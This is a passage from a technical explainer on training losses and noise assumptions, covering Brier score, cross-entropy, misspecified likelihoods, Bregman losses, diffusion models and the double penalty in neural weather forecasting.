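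Squared error can also train a classifier if we apply it to the softmax probabilities. The loss on an example is then the sum of (pₖ − yₖ)² over the classes, which is the Brier score, up to a factor of two when there are only two classes. Squared error is lowest at the conditional mean, and the mean of one-hot vectors is the list of class frequencies. For the ten labels of the blurred photograph, those frequencies are 0.7 and 0.3, so the Brier score, which is strictly proper, is lowest at the same probabilities as cross-entropy.

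The two losses penalize wrong answers differently. The table gives the average loss over the ten labels, with the Brier score computed only on the probability of "cat".

| Stated probability of "cat" | Cross-entropy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.210 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.250 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.294 |
| 0.999 | 2.073 | 0.299 |

As the probability given to a wrong label approaches 1, cross-entropy grows without limit, while the Brier score levels off at 1. If a network with a single logit gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and the label is "not cat", the slope of cross-entropy with respect to the logit is 0.99. The slope of the Brier score is only 0.02, so a network trained on it barely learns from its worst mistakes.

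Removing the softmax avoids this problem. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, computed squared error between the raw outputs and the one-hot vector. They used language, speech and vision networks with settings that other researchers had chosen for cross-entropy, and changed little except the learning rate and, for tasks with 42 or more classes, the scaling of the loss. Squared error gave equal or better accuracy in 22 of 28 tasks. On one speech benchmark, it lowered the word error rate from 10.6% to 9.8%. Cross-entropy did slightly better in vision, mostly because of a single network.

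These results are about accuracy, which depends only on which output is largest. With enough data, both losses make the output for the most probable class the largest, so it isn't surprising that their accuracy is often similar. Hui and Belkin did not study calibration. They call their loss the Brier score, although without a softmax the outputs can be negative or greater than 1.

### Is squared error a proper scoring rule?

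Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) state in *Too Sharp, Too Sure* that mean-squared error "is not a proper scoring rule". They trained networks on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that squared error made the networks severely underconfident.

Their explanation starts from the raw outputs. For one labelled image, squared error on the logits is lowest at the one-hot vector, with a 1 for the right class and 0 for the other nine. Before measuring calibration, they passed these logits through a softmax. The right class then gets a probability of

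e / (e + 9) = 0.23

A network that fits its training data perfectly therefore classifies every training example correctly, but with 23% confidence, giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.77. With 1,000 classes, the confidence would be 0.3%.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't support the general claim. A scoring rule applies to a probability forecast, but here the loss was computed on the raw outputs and the calibration test used their softmax. If the softmax had been part of the loss during training, the loss would have been the Brier score, and the best probability for the right class would have been 1. Testing the raw outputs would also have worked, since the raw output for the right class is already 1. *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) concludes nearly the opposite, that squared error is a natural choice for calibration,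 because it treats classification as regression on the label vectors.

Morosini and colleagues show that training logits with squared error and then applying a softmax gives the wrong probabilities. In the two-class example of the blurred photograph, the best raw outputs are 0.7 and 0.3. These are already the correct probabilities, but a softmax changes them to 0.60 and 0.40. The paper's main results use cross-entropy, so this mistake doesn't affect them.

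A loss can fail this test in theory and still give good calibration in practice. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (2023) proposes a loss that adds to cross-entropy the average squared logit of the wrong classes. On the ten labels of the photograph, this loss is lowest at a softmax probability of about 0.57 for "cat", so it isn't proper either. In one set of experiments, it gave better calibration than cross-entropy on 83 of 121 data sets. Pulling the logits towards zero makes the probabilities less extreme, which can help when a network trained on one label per example would otherwise be too confident.

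## What does training still find when the noise assumption is false?

With enough data, a flexible network trained on squared error finds the average of y for each x, whatever the shape of the noise. This is the main objection to reading the loss as a likelihood. An engineer who wants average house prices can use squared error without deciding whether the errors are Gaussian. Berzal's proof that squared error gives the conditional mean assumes no particular distribution, although Berzal also warns in the same text that maximum-likelihood estimates "will be inaccurate" if the assumed distribution fits the data badly.

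The proof takes three lines. Among all cases that share one x, let μ be the mean of y, and let m be the network's prediction. Then

average of (y − m)²
= average of (y − μ)² + 2(μ − m) × average of (y − μ) + (μ − m)²
= variance of y + (μ − m)²

The middle term vanishes because deviations from a mean average zero. Of the remaining terms, the prediction m affects only (μ − m)², which is smallest at m = μ. This holds even if the noise is skewed, has two peaks or varies in width with x.

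### What the proof needs

Mean-squared error requires y to have finite variance. Otherwise the average squared error is infinite for every prediction, so none is best. Cauchy noise doesn't even have a mean, and the average of a million Cauchy readings scatters as widely as a single reading. If the mean exists but the variance is infinite, we can subtract y² from the loss without changing which prediction fits best. This leaves m² − 2my, where m is the prediction, and its average is finite.

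Training also needs enough data, because the proof is about the average over all possible cases, while training uses only a sample. A network that fits every training point exactly has learned the noise along with the mean. The examples don't have to be independent, but their errors have to average out as the amount of data grows, and errors from a drifting instrument may not.

Finally, the network must be flexible enough to output μ at every x, and training must find those parameters.

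Image denoising uses this freedom. Monroy and colleagues describe Noise2Noise, which trains a network with one noisy photograph as the input and a second noisy photograph of the same scene as the target. If the noise in the second photograph averages zero and is independent of the noise in the first, the conditional mean of the target equals the conditional mean of the clean image. The network therefore learns to remove noise without seeing a clean photograph.

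Pairs of images with independent noise are often impossible to get, so Monroy and colleagues make two images from one noisy image by adding more noise. The noise in the two images is independent only if the added noise is chosen to fit the distribution of the original noise, so the shape of the noise matters again. For a denoiser that is linear in its input, matching the variance is enough, but more complicated denoisers need a closer match.

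### The closest wrong model

Maximum likelihood doesn't always recover the mean when the noise model is wrong. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, White (1982) shows that, under technical conditions, the estimates converge to the member of the model family with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. White credits Berk and Huber with first considering whether the estimates converge.

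Suppose the waiting times at a clinic follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes. Short waits are the most common, but a few waits are very long. The table shows what training would find with unlimited data under two wrong noise models.

| Model | Centre | Waits below zero | Waits over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | mean 10, median 6.9 | 0% | 5.0% |
| Closest Gaussian | 10 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
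| Closest Laplace | 6.9 | 18.4% | 1.8% |

Both models have the wrong shape. They predict many waits below zero and too few long ones, but the Gaussian has the right mean and the Laplace has the right median. White warns in the abstract that the estimator "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest".

White also showed that a wrong model invalidates the standard tests, and gave a corrected formula for the variance of the estimates. For a single parameter, let A be the average curvature of the per-example loss at the best fit, and B the average of its squared slope. If the model is right, A equals B, and the variance of the estimate from n examples is about 1/(An). If the model is wrong, the variance is about B/(A²n). With several parameters, A and B are matrices, and the formula becomes A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n. Statisticians call this the sandwich because B lies between two copies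 of A⁻¹. Huber derived it in 1967, according to *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024).

For example, least squares can fit y = βx to 100 measurements, half with x = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 1, and half with x = 3 and a noise standard deviation of 3. It assumes one variance for all of them and estimates it at about 5, which gives A = 1 and B = 1.64. The usual formula puts the standard error of β at 0.10, but the sandwich formula gives the correct value, 0.128. The estimate of β is right on average whichever formula is used. The gap between A and B is evidence that the noise model is wrong, and White based a test for misspecification on it.

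The sandwich correction doesn't change which quantity the model estimates. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) summarizes this as "Variance robustness is not target robustness." For the clinic, the Laplace model with a sandwich variance gives a valid error bar around 6.9 minutes, but that figure estimates the median, so it doesn't help a manager who needs the mean.

### Which losses find the mean

Gourieroux, Monfort and Trognon (1984), in *Pseudo maximum likelihood methods*, worked out which likelihoods recover the mean even when the rest of the distribution is wrong. They are the ones of the form

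p(y) = exp(a(m) + b(y) + c(m) × y)

where m is the mean of the distribution and a, b and c are functions. Statisticians call this a linear exponential family, because y multiplies a function of m without being squared or otherwise transformed.

The reason lies in the slope of the negative log-likelihood with respect to m, which is −a′(m) − c′(m)y. If the data really came from this distribution, the slope would average zero at the true mean, so a′(m) must equal −c′(m)m. Substituting this gives

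slope = c′(m) × (m − y)

The average slope is therefore c′(m)(m − μ) for any distribution of y with mean μ. It is zero only at m = μ.

| Noise model | Loss, without constants | Slope | What it finds under any noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, fixed variance | (y − m)²/2 | m − y | mean |
| Poisson | m − y log m | (m − y)/m | mean |
| Bernoulli | −y log m − (1 − y) log(1 − m) | (m − y)/(m(1 − m)) | mean |
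| Gamma, fixed shape | log m + y/m | (m − y)/m² | mean |
| Laplace | \|y − m\| | +1 or −1 | median |

The gamma distribution describes positive quantities whose scatter grows in proportion to their size, such as the speckle in radar images.

The Poisson row qualifies the earlier rule that a Poisson model needs raw counts. The model needs them to get the variance right, but the Poisson loss can find the mean of any nonnegative targets, including fractions and rescaled counts.

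Banerjee, Guo and Wang (2005), in *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor*, reached a similar answer by starting from losses instead of distributions. To build a Bregman loss, take a strictly convex function φ, one whose graph curves upwards, and draw the tangent to it at m. The loss is the height of φ above that tangent at y:

D(y, m) = φ(y) − φ(m) − φ′(m)(y − m)

Choosing φ(y) = y² gives squared error, and φ(y) = y log y gives the Poisson loss plus terms that don't involve m. The construction also works for vectors, and *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (2024) lists cross-entropy over several classes as another case.

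The slope of D with respect to m is φ″(m)(m − y), the same form as before, so the proof from the start of this section carries over. *ItDPDM* (2025), which uses the result for image generation with Poisson noise, shows that predicting m instead of μ raises the expected loss by exactly D(μ, m). For squared error this is (μ − m)². Banerjee and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, Bregman losses are the only ones for which the conditional mean is always the best prediction.

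A loss outside this class can still find the mean for some kinds of noise. Dimitriadis, Fissler and Ziegel (2022) point out in *Characterizing M-estimators* that the mean and median coincide if every distribution under study is symmetric. In that case, absolute error also finds the mean. Symmetry is still an assumption about the noise, but it is much weaker than assuming the noise is Laplace.

Their main theorem shows that, given a wide enough range of possible distributions, a loss leads to the right parameters only if its average is lowest at the quantity the model predicts. Some quantities, such as the mode (the most common value of y), have no such loss, so no choice of training loss will reliably find them.

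A loss that suits one quantity can also mislead when used to compare models. *Loss functions arising from the index of agreement* (2025) notes that for skewed data, a model trained for the mean scores better on squared error, and one trained for the median scores better on absolute error. At the clinic, predicting the mean of 10 minutes gives a mean-squared error of 100, and predicting the median of 6.9 gives 109. The ranking reverses under mean absolute error, which is 7.4 for the mean and 6.9 for the median.

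### What the wrong noise model still costs

In 1823, Gauss defended least squares on the grounds that it has the smallest variance among linear estimates that are right on average. This argument developed into the Gauss–Markov theorem, which requires the true mean to be a weighted sum of known features, and the errors to average zero, have equal variances and be uncorrelated.

The theorem's restriction to linear estimates matters because a median, which isn't linear in the targets, needs only about half as much data as the mean for the same accuracy under Laplace noise. Under Gaussian noise, no estimate that is right on average, linear or not, beats least squares. The Gaussian assumption therefore matters for accuracy, although least squares estimates the mean without it. The theorem also doesn't cover most neural networks, because their outputs aren't weighted sums of fixed features. It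 does apply if someone freezes all the layers except the last and fits that one by least squares.

Training with any of these losses can find the mean, but some require more data than others. *The Efficiency Gap* (2020) therefore searches the full list of valid losses for the most efficient one. The differences come from how each loss weights the errors, as the slopes in the table show. The Poisson loss, for example, weights them correctly only if the variance is proportional to the mean.

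A false noise assumption also makes error bars less reliable, as the measurements at x = 1 and x = 3 showed. The sandwich formula corrects the error bar on an estimated parameter, but not a predicted range for the next y, which depends on the shape and width of the noise at that x. A 95% band of 1.96σ around the clinic's mean runs from −9.6 to 29.6 minutes. It contains 95% of the waits, but all the waits it misses are long.

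### When the model cannot reach the mean

The results above assume that the network can output the conditional mean. If it can't, the loss also determines which errors remain after training. For example, suppose y = x², with x uniform between 0 and 1, and the model can output only a constant. The best constant under squared error is the mean of y, which is 1/3. Under absolute error it is the median, 1/4, because half of the x values lie below 1/2, where y is below 1/4.

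This example has no noise, since x determines y exactly. Fitting a Gaussian likelihood would still give a noise estimate of σ = 0.30, because the fit treats the model's own errors as scatter in the data.

Every Bregman loss gives the same constant, 1/3. The losses give different fits once the model can vary with x but still can't match the mean of y at every x. Here are the best lines through the origin, y = ax, for the same data.

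| Loss | Best a | Prediction at x = 0.1, where y = 0.01 | Prediction at x = 1, where y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.75 |
| Absolute error | 0.71 | 0.071 | 0.71 |
| Poisson | 0.67 | 0.067 | 0.67 |
| Gamma | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.50 |

With a flexible model, all four losses would give x². With the line, the Poisson and gamma losses give more weight to errors where the prediction is small, so the fit is worse at the top of the range.

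The best a under squared error also depends on the distribution of inputs. If x runs only from 0 to 0.5, it falls from 0.75 to 0.375. An engineer whose model is too simple therefore has to decide which errors matter, and can't do that just from knowing that squared error finds the mean.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. They are trained with squared error, even though the Gaussian noise model for the target is plainly false.

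Let the target y be a clean image and the input x a noisy version of it:

x = ay + sε

Here ε is Gaussian noise, and a and s are known numbers that set the noise level. The network receives x and the noise level and predicts y. If it is expressive enough, squared error leads it to the mean of all the clean images that could have produced x, as *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) explains. Write μ(x) for that mean. Tweedie's formula then gives the direction in which noisy images become more probable:

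slope of the log density at x = (aμ(x) − x) / s²

This slope is what the generator needs to remove a little noise, so the conditional mean is the right thing to learn.

The target can be far from Gaussian, even for a single pixel. Suppose y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and a = s = 1. The conditional mean is then tanh(x), which rises from −1 to +1. At x = 0 the mean is 0, and a Gaussian centred there would make 0 the most probable value, but the pixel is never 0. Tweedie's formula still gives the exact slope, tanh(x) − x.

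For a finite training set, *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) describes the optimal denoiser as an average of the training images, weighted by how probable each one is given x. The possible targets are therefore separate images, not a Gaussian distribution around their average. The paper also reports that networks of three different designs all departed from this optimum in the same way at some noise levels. This is fortunate because a generator that used the exact optimum would only reproduce its training images. The proof, by contrast, is about unlimited data.

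The mean is enough only if the steps are small, because the slightly cleaner image is then nearly Gaussian given x, with its centre determined by μ(x). De Bortoli, Galashov and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Diffusion Models with Scoring Rules*, explain that the usual method recovers the data distribution as the number of steps grows, but approximates it poorly when the steps are large. For the single pixel, jumping straight from x = 0 to the predicted clean value gives 0, which is neither of the two possible clean values.

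Their remedy is to train for the whole distribution of y given x. The network receives an extra random input, so it can produce different clean images from the same x. The loss is the average distance from these samples to the true image, minus λ/2 times the average distance between pairs of samples. At λ = 1 this is a strictly proper scoring rule. If the true distribution is Gaussian, the Gaussian that minimizes this loss has the right mean for any λ above zero, but at λ = 0.5 its variance is a seventh of the true value.

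In this special case, the mean does carry information about the spread. The pixel is either −1 or +1 and has mean tanh(x), so its variance is 1 − tanh²(x), which is also the slope of tanh(x). Yesiltepe, Berner and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Matching Distillation*, prove much more generally that if the denoiser is exact, its outputs at a range of shifted inputs determine the whole distribution of clean images given x. They used those outputs to train generators that need only four steps, and the images for a given prompt were more varied than those from competing methods. They also trained the generators against a second network that tried to tell generated images from reference images, so matching means may not fully explain the results.

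This works because the designers of a diffusion model add the noise in x themselves. That noise is Gaussian with a known width, even though y given x is not Gaussian. In house-price data, no known noise has been added to the floor area, so we can't work out the scatter in prices from a network that learns only the mean price.

Practitioners also depart from the likelihood in how they weight the noise levels of a diffusion model. The theory usually prescribes a weight for each level, but practitioners have ignored or adjusted these weights since the early models. Billera, Nordlinder and Murrell (2025), in *Time dependent loss reweighting for flow matching and diffusion models*, prove that a broad class of positive weights and Bregman losses leads to the same ideal solution. The weights would make no difference if there were a separate model for each combination of noisy image and noise level.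 In practice, one network of limited size handles them all, so the weights influence where it makes its errors, much as the choice of loss did for the straight line.

### Describing the data or eliciting one quantity

A loss used to describe the data has to correspond to the right distribution of y at every x, but a loss used only to estimate one quantity of that distribution just has to be lowest, on average, when the prediction equals that quantity. *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (2025) calls a model fitted for the second purpose semiparametric, because it specifies how the quantity depends on x and leaves the rest of the distribution unspecified.

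Whether the false noise assumption matters depends on how the fitted model is used. If the clinic sees 500 patients and the manager wants their total waiting time, the mean of 10 minutes gives the right answer, 5,000 minutes. If the manager wants to know how many patients will wait more than half an hour, the fitted Gaussian gives about 11 when the true figure is about 25, an error that more data would not fix.

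When a single label is coded 0 or 1, its mean is the probability of a 1. A network trained with cross-entropy that finds the conditional mean has therefore also found the label's full probability distribution given the input. This is not guaranteed for a price or a waiting time, because different distributions can have the same mean.

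## How do real measurements differ from independent Gaussian noise?

Real measurements commonly differ from independent Gaussian noise in four ways: the variance changes with the input, large errors occur more often than under a Gaussian, one input can have several distinct answers, and errors in different outputs are correlated. Minimizing squared error can still recover the conditional mean except when the tails are extremely heavy, but the fitted Gaussian describes the data poorly. In image and weather prediction, the conditional mean is often not what people want.

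### Camera noise grows with brightness

A camera sensor counts photons, and the count varies at random with a variance equal to its mean. The electronics add noise of their own, even with the lens cap on. Bhatt and Kaiser (2025), in *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC*, model the total variance as

σ² = aμ + b

Here μ is the average brightness of the pixel, aμ is the photon noise and b is the noise from the electronics. To measure a and b, they took pairs of photos of a plain poster board at many exposure times and computed the variance of the difference within each pair. They used Huber's loss to find outliers, then fitted a line to the remaining points by least squares. For an iPhone 11 Pro at one sensitivity setting, the line explained 99.95% of the variation in the measured variance.

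Suppose the variance of a pixel's noise is 0.01 times its brightness plus 0.0001, with full brightness at 1. The standard deviation is then 0.024 for a pixel with brightness 0.05 and 0.090 for one with brightness 0.8. A model with constant variance, fitted to equal numbers of both, would use a standard deviation of 0.066. Its 95% band would contain practically every reading of the dark pixel but only 85% of the readings of the bright one. The Gaussian shape is less of a problem here. *RAW-Domain Degradation Models for Realistic Smartphone Super-Resolution* (2026) describes a Gaussian with this kind of brightness-dependent variance as a widely adopted model for modern sensors.

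On the iPhone, the noise also depended on the rest of the scene. The phone's software smooths plain areas even in raw files, so the poster board had less noise than similar areas in textured scenes. Bhatt and Kaiser corrected their model with textured photographs. They then ran a denoising network on real photographs and on clean photographs with artificial noise. For the main camera, the network's scores on real and artificial noise differed by 5.3 decibels when the artificial noise came from the manufacturer's model and by 1.9 decibels when it came from theirs.

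### Laboratories disagree too often

In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, such as drug effects and particle masses. For each pair of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey divided the difference by their combined reported uncertainty. The table shows how often the result exceeded 2 and 5.

| Data | Above 2 | Above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian errors, correct uncertainties | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
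| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

Student-t distributions with ν between about 2 and 3 fitted these ratios far better than a Gaussian did. At ν = 2, the variance and the average squared error are both infinite.

Heavy tails in the pooled ratios don't prove that any one laboratory's errors are non-Gaussian. They would also appear if every laboratory had Gaussian errors but some understated their uncertainty. A Student-t variable is a Gaussian variable with a random variance, and *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models* (Pandey, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) generates Student-t noise this way. For a network that can't distinguish the laboratories that understate their uncertainty from the rest, the noise is heavy-tailed either way.

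Some of these errors are also shared between readings. At the LEP particle collider, leakage currents from a nearby electric railway disturbed the magnetic field, and for the first five years physicists did not think to account for this when measuring the mass of the Z boson.

Weather has heavy tails too. Pandey and colleagues found that standard diffusion models missed rare extremes in a detailed American weather data set. *Adapting Noise to Data*, a 2025 paper, used a version of the same data. Its Gaussian baseline got the frequency of the heaviest 0.1% of rainfall wrong by 97%, compared with 89% for Student-t noise and 76% for a learned noise distribution. But these are the tails of the rainfall itself, while the noise model behind squared error describes errors around a prediction. Designers also add the Gaussian noise in these generators themselves, so the results are only indirect evidence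 about the training loss.

### A shirt that could be red or green

If a target is +1 or −1 with equal chance, like the diffusion model's single pixel at x = 0, the average squared error of a prediction m is 1 + m². The prediction with the lowest error is therefore 0, a value the target never takes. Switching to absolute error doesn't help, because its average is 1 for every prediction between −1 and +1.

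A network that adds colour to black-and-white photographs receives the lightness of each pixel and predicts two colour numbers, one of which runs from green to red. If a shirt is equally likely to be green or red, the average is grey. *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016) points out that squared error therefore favours greyish pictures, and that the average of several plausible colours need not be plausible itself. *Multiple Hypothesis Colorization* (2016) reports that a system trained with squared error made clothing greyish but got sky and grass almost exactly right. Sky and grass have only one likely colour, so their mean is a good prediction.

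*Colorful Image Colorization* instead divides the colours into classes and trains with cross-entropy, which can give high probabilities to red and green and a low one to grey. According to the survey *Computer-aided Colorization State-of-the-science* (2024), this change from regression to classification significantly improved colour saturation. It doesn't make the pixels' colours consistent with each other, so drawing each pixel's colour separately from these probabilities would turn the shirt into red and green speckle.

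### Errors that cover many pixels

In *Structured Uncertainty Prediction Networks* (2018), Dorta, Vicente and colleagues studied a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a photograph to a short code and rebuilds it from that code. The target is the input photograph, which is fixed, so the noise is the detail that the code leaves out or the network fails to rebuild. In photographs of faces, this detail forms patterns across many pixels, so adding independent noise to a smooth rebuilt face gives a face covered in static. *Training VAEs Under Structured Residuals* (2018) found that the errors were also highly correlated between the red, green and blue channels.

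To measure how much the independence assumption worsens a model's fit, Dorta and colleagues generated curves of 50 points with correlated noise of known covariance. On new curves, the average negative log-likelihood was 18.7 under the true covariance, 42.6 for a network that learned a separate variance for each point, and 21.1 for one that also learned the correlations. Images are harder because a full covariance matrix for 64 × 64 pixels has more than 8 million distinct entries, so they used a restricted form in which each pixel interacts directly only with its neighbours.

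### A storm in the wrong place

Weather forecasts have all of these problems. GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the next input. Each step produces about 86 million numbers. Its developers trained it with a weighted squared error, and its forecasts are too smooth, with storms that are too weak.

Suppose a storm will add 10 m/s to the wind in exactly one of four neighbouring grid cells, each equally likely. A forecast that puts the full storm in the wrong cell is off by 10 m/s in two cells, the one where the storm occurs and the one where it was forecast. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, and it gives the forecast a total squared error of 200, compared with 100 for a forecast with no storm.

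| Forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Full storm in one cell, chosen by guessing | 150 |
| No storm | 100 |
| 2.5 m/s in all four cells | 75 |

The best score goes to the conditional mean, a faint breeze spread over the whole area.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive the general rule. Let the truth have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the forecast have mean 0, standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the truth. The expected squared error is

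1 + σ² − 2ρσ

For a given ρ, the mean-squared error is smallest when σ = ρ, because its slope with respect to σ is 2σ − 2ρ. With ρ = 0.6, a forecast of realistic amplitude (σ = 1) has an error of 0.80, while a damped forecast with σ = 0.6 has an error of 0.64. If ρ is below 0.5, a forecast of realistic amplitude has a larger error than always predicting the mean, which has an error of 1.

Subich and colleagues state the result for Gaussian variables, but the calculation uses only means, variances and a correlation. The result also agrees with the earlier one about conditional means. The damped forecast has variance 0.36, and the remaining 0.64 is variance in the truth that the forecast can't predict.

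The same rule applies at each spatial scale. Any map of the globe is a sum of waves, which meteorologists label by wavenumber, roughly the number of wavelengths that fit around the Earth. Wavenumber 100 corresponds to about 400 km. The squared error of the whole map is the sum of the errors at each wavenumber, so training damps a scale more when the model predicts it less well. When Subich and colleagues followed a coarser version of GraphCast through training, the amplitude of its forecasts at 400 km closely tracked their correlation with the truth.

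### A loss that keeps the amplitude

For one variable, the expected squared error can also be written as

(σ − 1)² + 2σ(1 − ρ)

The second part gets smaller as σ does, which is what rewards damping. Subich and colleagues replace it so that a forecast can't gain by shrinking:

(σ − 1)² + 2 max(σ², 1)(1 − ρ)

This is lowest at σ = 1 for any ρ. The full loss adds up the same calculation over every wavenumber. Here are the two losses for ρ = 0.6.

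| Forecast amplitude σ | Squared error | Modified loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 1.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.19 |

Subich and colleagues trained the published GraphCast model further with this loss, which took about 26 days on one graphics processor. In five-day forecasts, the original model had lost a quarter of the true energy at a wavelength of about 1,250 km, and more at shorter wavelengths. The retrained model kept a roughly realistic amount down to about 160 km and had too much at shorter wavelengths. They describe this as an improvement in effective resolution from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the two figures use different criteria, because the first is based on a loss of energy and the second on an excess.

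The change in loss made the forecasts sharper, since further training with ordinary squared error or absolute error left them too smooth. Both the original and the retrained model put Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position five days ahead, but the original made it unrealistically weak. Across the tropical cyclones of summer 2022, the retrained model predicted strength better and position equally well, but its short-range rainfall forecasts got worse. Subich and colleagues explain that rain is local and never negative, so its waves don't behave like the Gaussian ones that motivated the loss.

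Sharper forecasts didn't always give better probabilities. Subich and colleagues combined nine forecasts, started 12 hours apart, into a makeshift ensemble and scored it with a proper scoring rule. The model retrained with absolute error came first in eight of the 12 main comparisons, and the one retrained with the modified loss came first in the other four.

A sharp forecast should have a higher squared error than the conditional mean. In *FastNet*, Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025) tested the modified loss on a weather model from the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute, and found that it could slightly increase the root-mean-squared error when used alone. Combined with a penalty on errors in the horizontal gradients, it produced a sharper model with almost the same error as one trained on squared error. This is probably because fine scales hold little of the total energy, so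 errors there barely affect the total error.

The reward for smoothing may also have little effect on comparisons between models. *ThousandWorlds* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the climates of planets around other stars, scored each method with both mean-squared error and the modified loss. The square root of the modified loss was 9% to 14% higher than the root-mean-squared error, but the ranking of the methods hardly changed.

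The modified loss depends on more than the difference between forecast and truth, so it doesn't correspond to a simple noise model. Subich and colleagues do, however, consider which amplitude maximum likelihood would favour if the forecast were a Gaussian draw correlated with the truth, and find that it never falls below about 0.66 of the true amplitude. Their formula omits a factor of ½ before the logarithm of the variance, and restoring it raises that minimum to 0.87. With either value, this likelihood damps an uncertain forecast much less than squared error does when the correlation is low.

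### Why small features disappear first

Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, prove that a forecast equal to the conditional mean loses, at each wavenumber, exactly as much energy as there is unpredictable variance. This follows from the law of total variance and doesn't assume Gaussian noise. To explain why small features lose the most, they consider a wave of amplitude A and wavenumber ℓ that the forecast displaces by an angle Δ around the globe. Its average squared error is

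A²(1 − cos(ℓΔ)), or about ½A²ℓ²Δ² for small shifts

They conclude that the penalty for a 50 km shift is 1,600 times as large at wavenumber 200 as at wavenumber 5. But 50 km is a quarter of a wavelength at wavenumber 200, which is too far for the approximation, and the exact formula gives about 1,300. The comparison also assumes equal amplitudes. The atmosphere has roughly ten thousand times less energy at wavenumber 200, according to the energy spectrum in the same paper, so the penalty for displacing the planetary wave is larger in absolute terms. A small feature is worth suppressing because the penalty for displacing it is large relative to its own energy.

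Garg and colleagues also set the threshold too high when they say that leaving a feature out becomes the better choice once the uncertainty in its position exceeds about half a wavelength. Leaving out the wave gives a mean-squared error of A²/2, and by their formula a wave displaced by only one sixth of a wavelength gives the same error. At half a wavelength the error is 2A², four times as large as with no wave.

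The prediction that minimizes squared error can also be a weakened wave, between the full wave and none. If the shift is Gaussian with standard deviation s, the conditional mean keeps the wave but multiplies its energy by exp(−(2πs/λ)²), where λ is the wavelength. A 500 km wave loses half its energy when s is 66 km. Garg and colleagues infer a position error of at least 250 km from a similar loss in five-day forecasts.

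They also argue that errors grow faster at smaller scales, but their formula gives that result only below wavelengths of roughly 500 to 1,000 km, and gives the opposite at longer wavelengths. The basic explanation doesn't depend on this argument, because the same shift in kilometres is a larger fraction of a shorter wave.

Garg and colleagues also compared ten weather models on 30 starting dates. By day five, all seven models trained with squared error had lost energy at small scales, while the three trained with other losses had largely kept it. But the seven models' scores for the resolution of wind forecasts, where 1 is best, ranged from 0.05 to 1.00 at day five. Some of that range may come from the score, which doesn't penalise excess energy, and some from differences in data and training, which they acknowledge they can't separate. The GraphCast retraining is stronger evidence about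 the loss because it compared different losses on the same model and data.

### Blurred means and unrealistic noise

In the four-cell storm, the forecast of 2.5 m/s in every cell is blurred, but it is the correct conditional mean. Over many such days it matches the average extra wind in each cell, and the four values add up to the right total of 10 m/s. More data wouldn't sharpen it. But it underestimates the strongest wind, because one cell always gets the full 10 m/s.

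The other fault is the noise around that mean. Squared error implies independent Gaussian noise in each cell, with σ = 4.3 here, so a sample might be 7, −3, 4 and 1. Giving each cell the right distribution isn't enough if the cells stay independent, because when each has a storm with probability 1/4, 32% of samples have no storm and 26% have two or more. Gaussian noise with the right correlations keeps the total at 10, but it still spreads the wind over several cells instead of producing one storm.

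Dorta and colleagues blame overly smooth predictions on the assumption that pixels are independent, but that assumption explains only the static in the samples. The predictions are blurry because a flexible enough network trained with a Gaussian loss learns to predict the conditional mean, whether or not the loss includes correlations between pixels. Their method keeps the smooth face and adds correlated detail to it.

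A model trained with Subich and colleagues' loss instead gives up the conditional mean to produce a sharper forecast. It still produces only one map from each starting state, so it doesn't show where else the storm might go. Forecasters get that information from an ensemble of forecasts, which some recent weather models generate by adding noise to their parameters.

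## How do real labels differ from independent draws?

Cross-entropy treats each label as one independent draw from the class probabilities for that input. To collect such labels, a researcher would show each photograph to one person picked at random, record the answer, and keep every photograph. Researchers rarely do this. They usually ask several people, reduce the answers to one label, and discard the doubtful photographs, so the remaining labels make people look more certain than they are.

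Students paid by the hour labelled the photographs in CIFAR-10, for example, and were told that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly leaving one out. The collection's author then checked every label personally, as Aitchison recounts in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). The students also had to reject any photograph with two roughly equally prominent objects, according to *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (Noci, Roth and colleagues, 2021). The builders of ImageNet, a much larger collection, included a photograph only if several online workers agreed.

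In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each label records the digit the writer meant rather than a viewer's judgment. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) showed each digit in a subset of MNIST to about six people. The viewers were unanimous on 60% of the images, and on about 3% their majority choice differed from the original label. For each image, they answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9, which gave them more ways to disagree than choosing a single digit would have.

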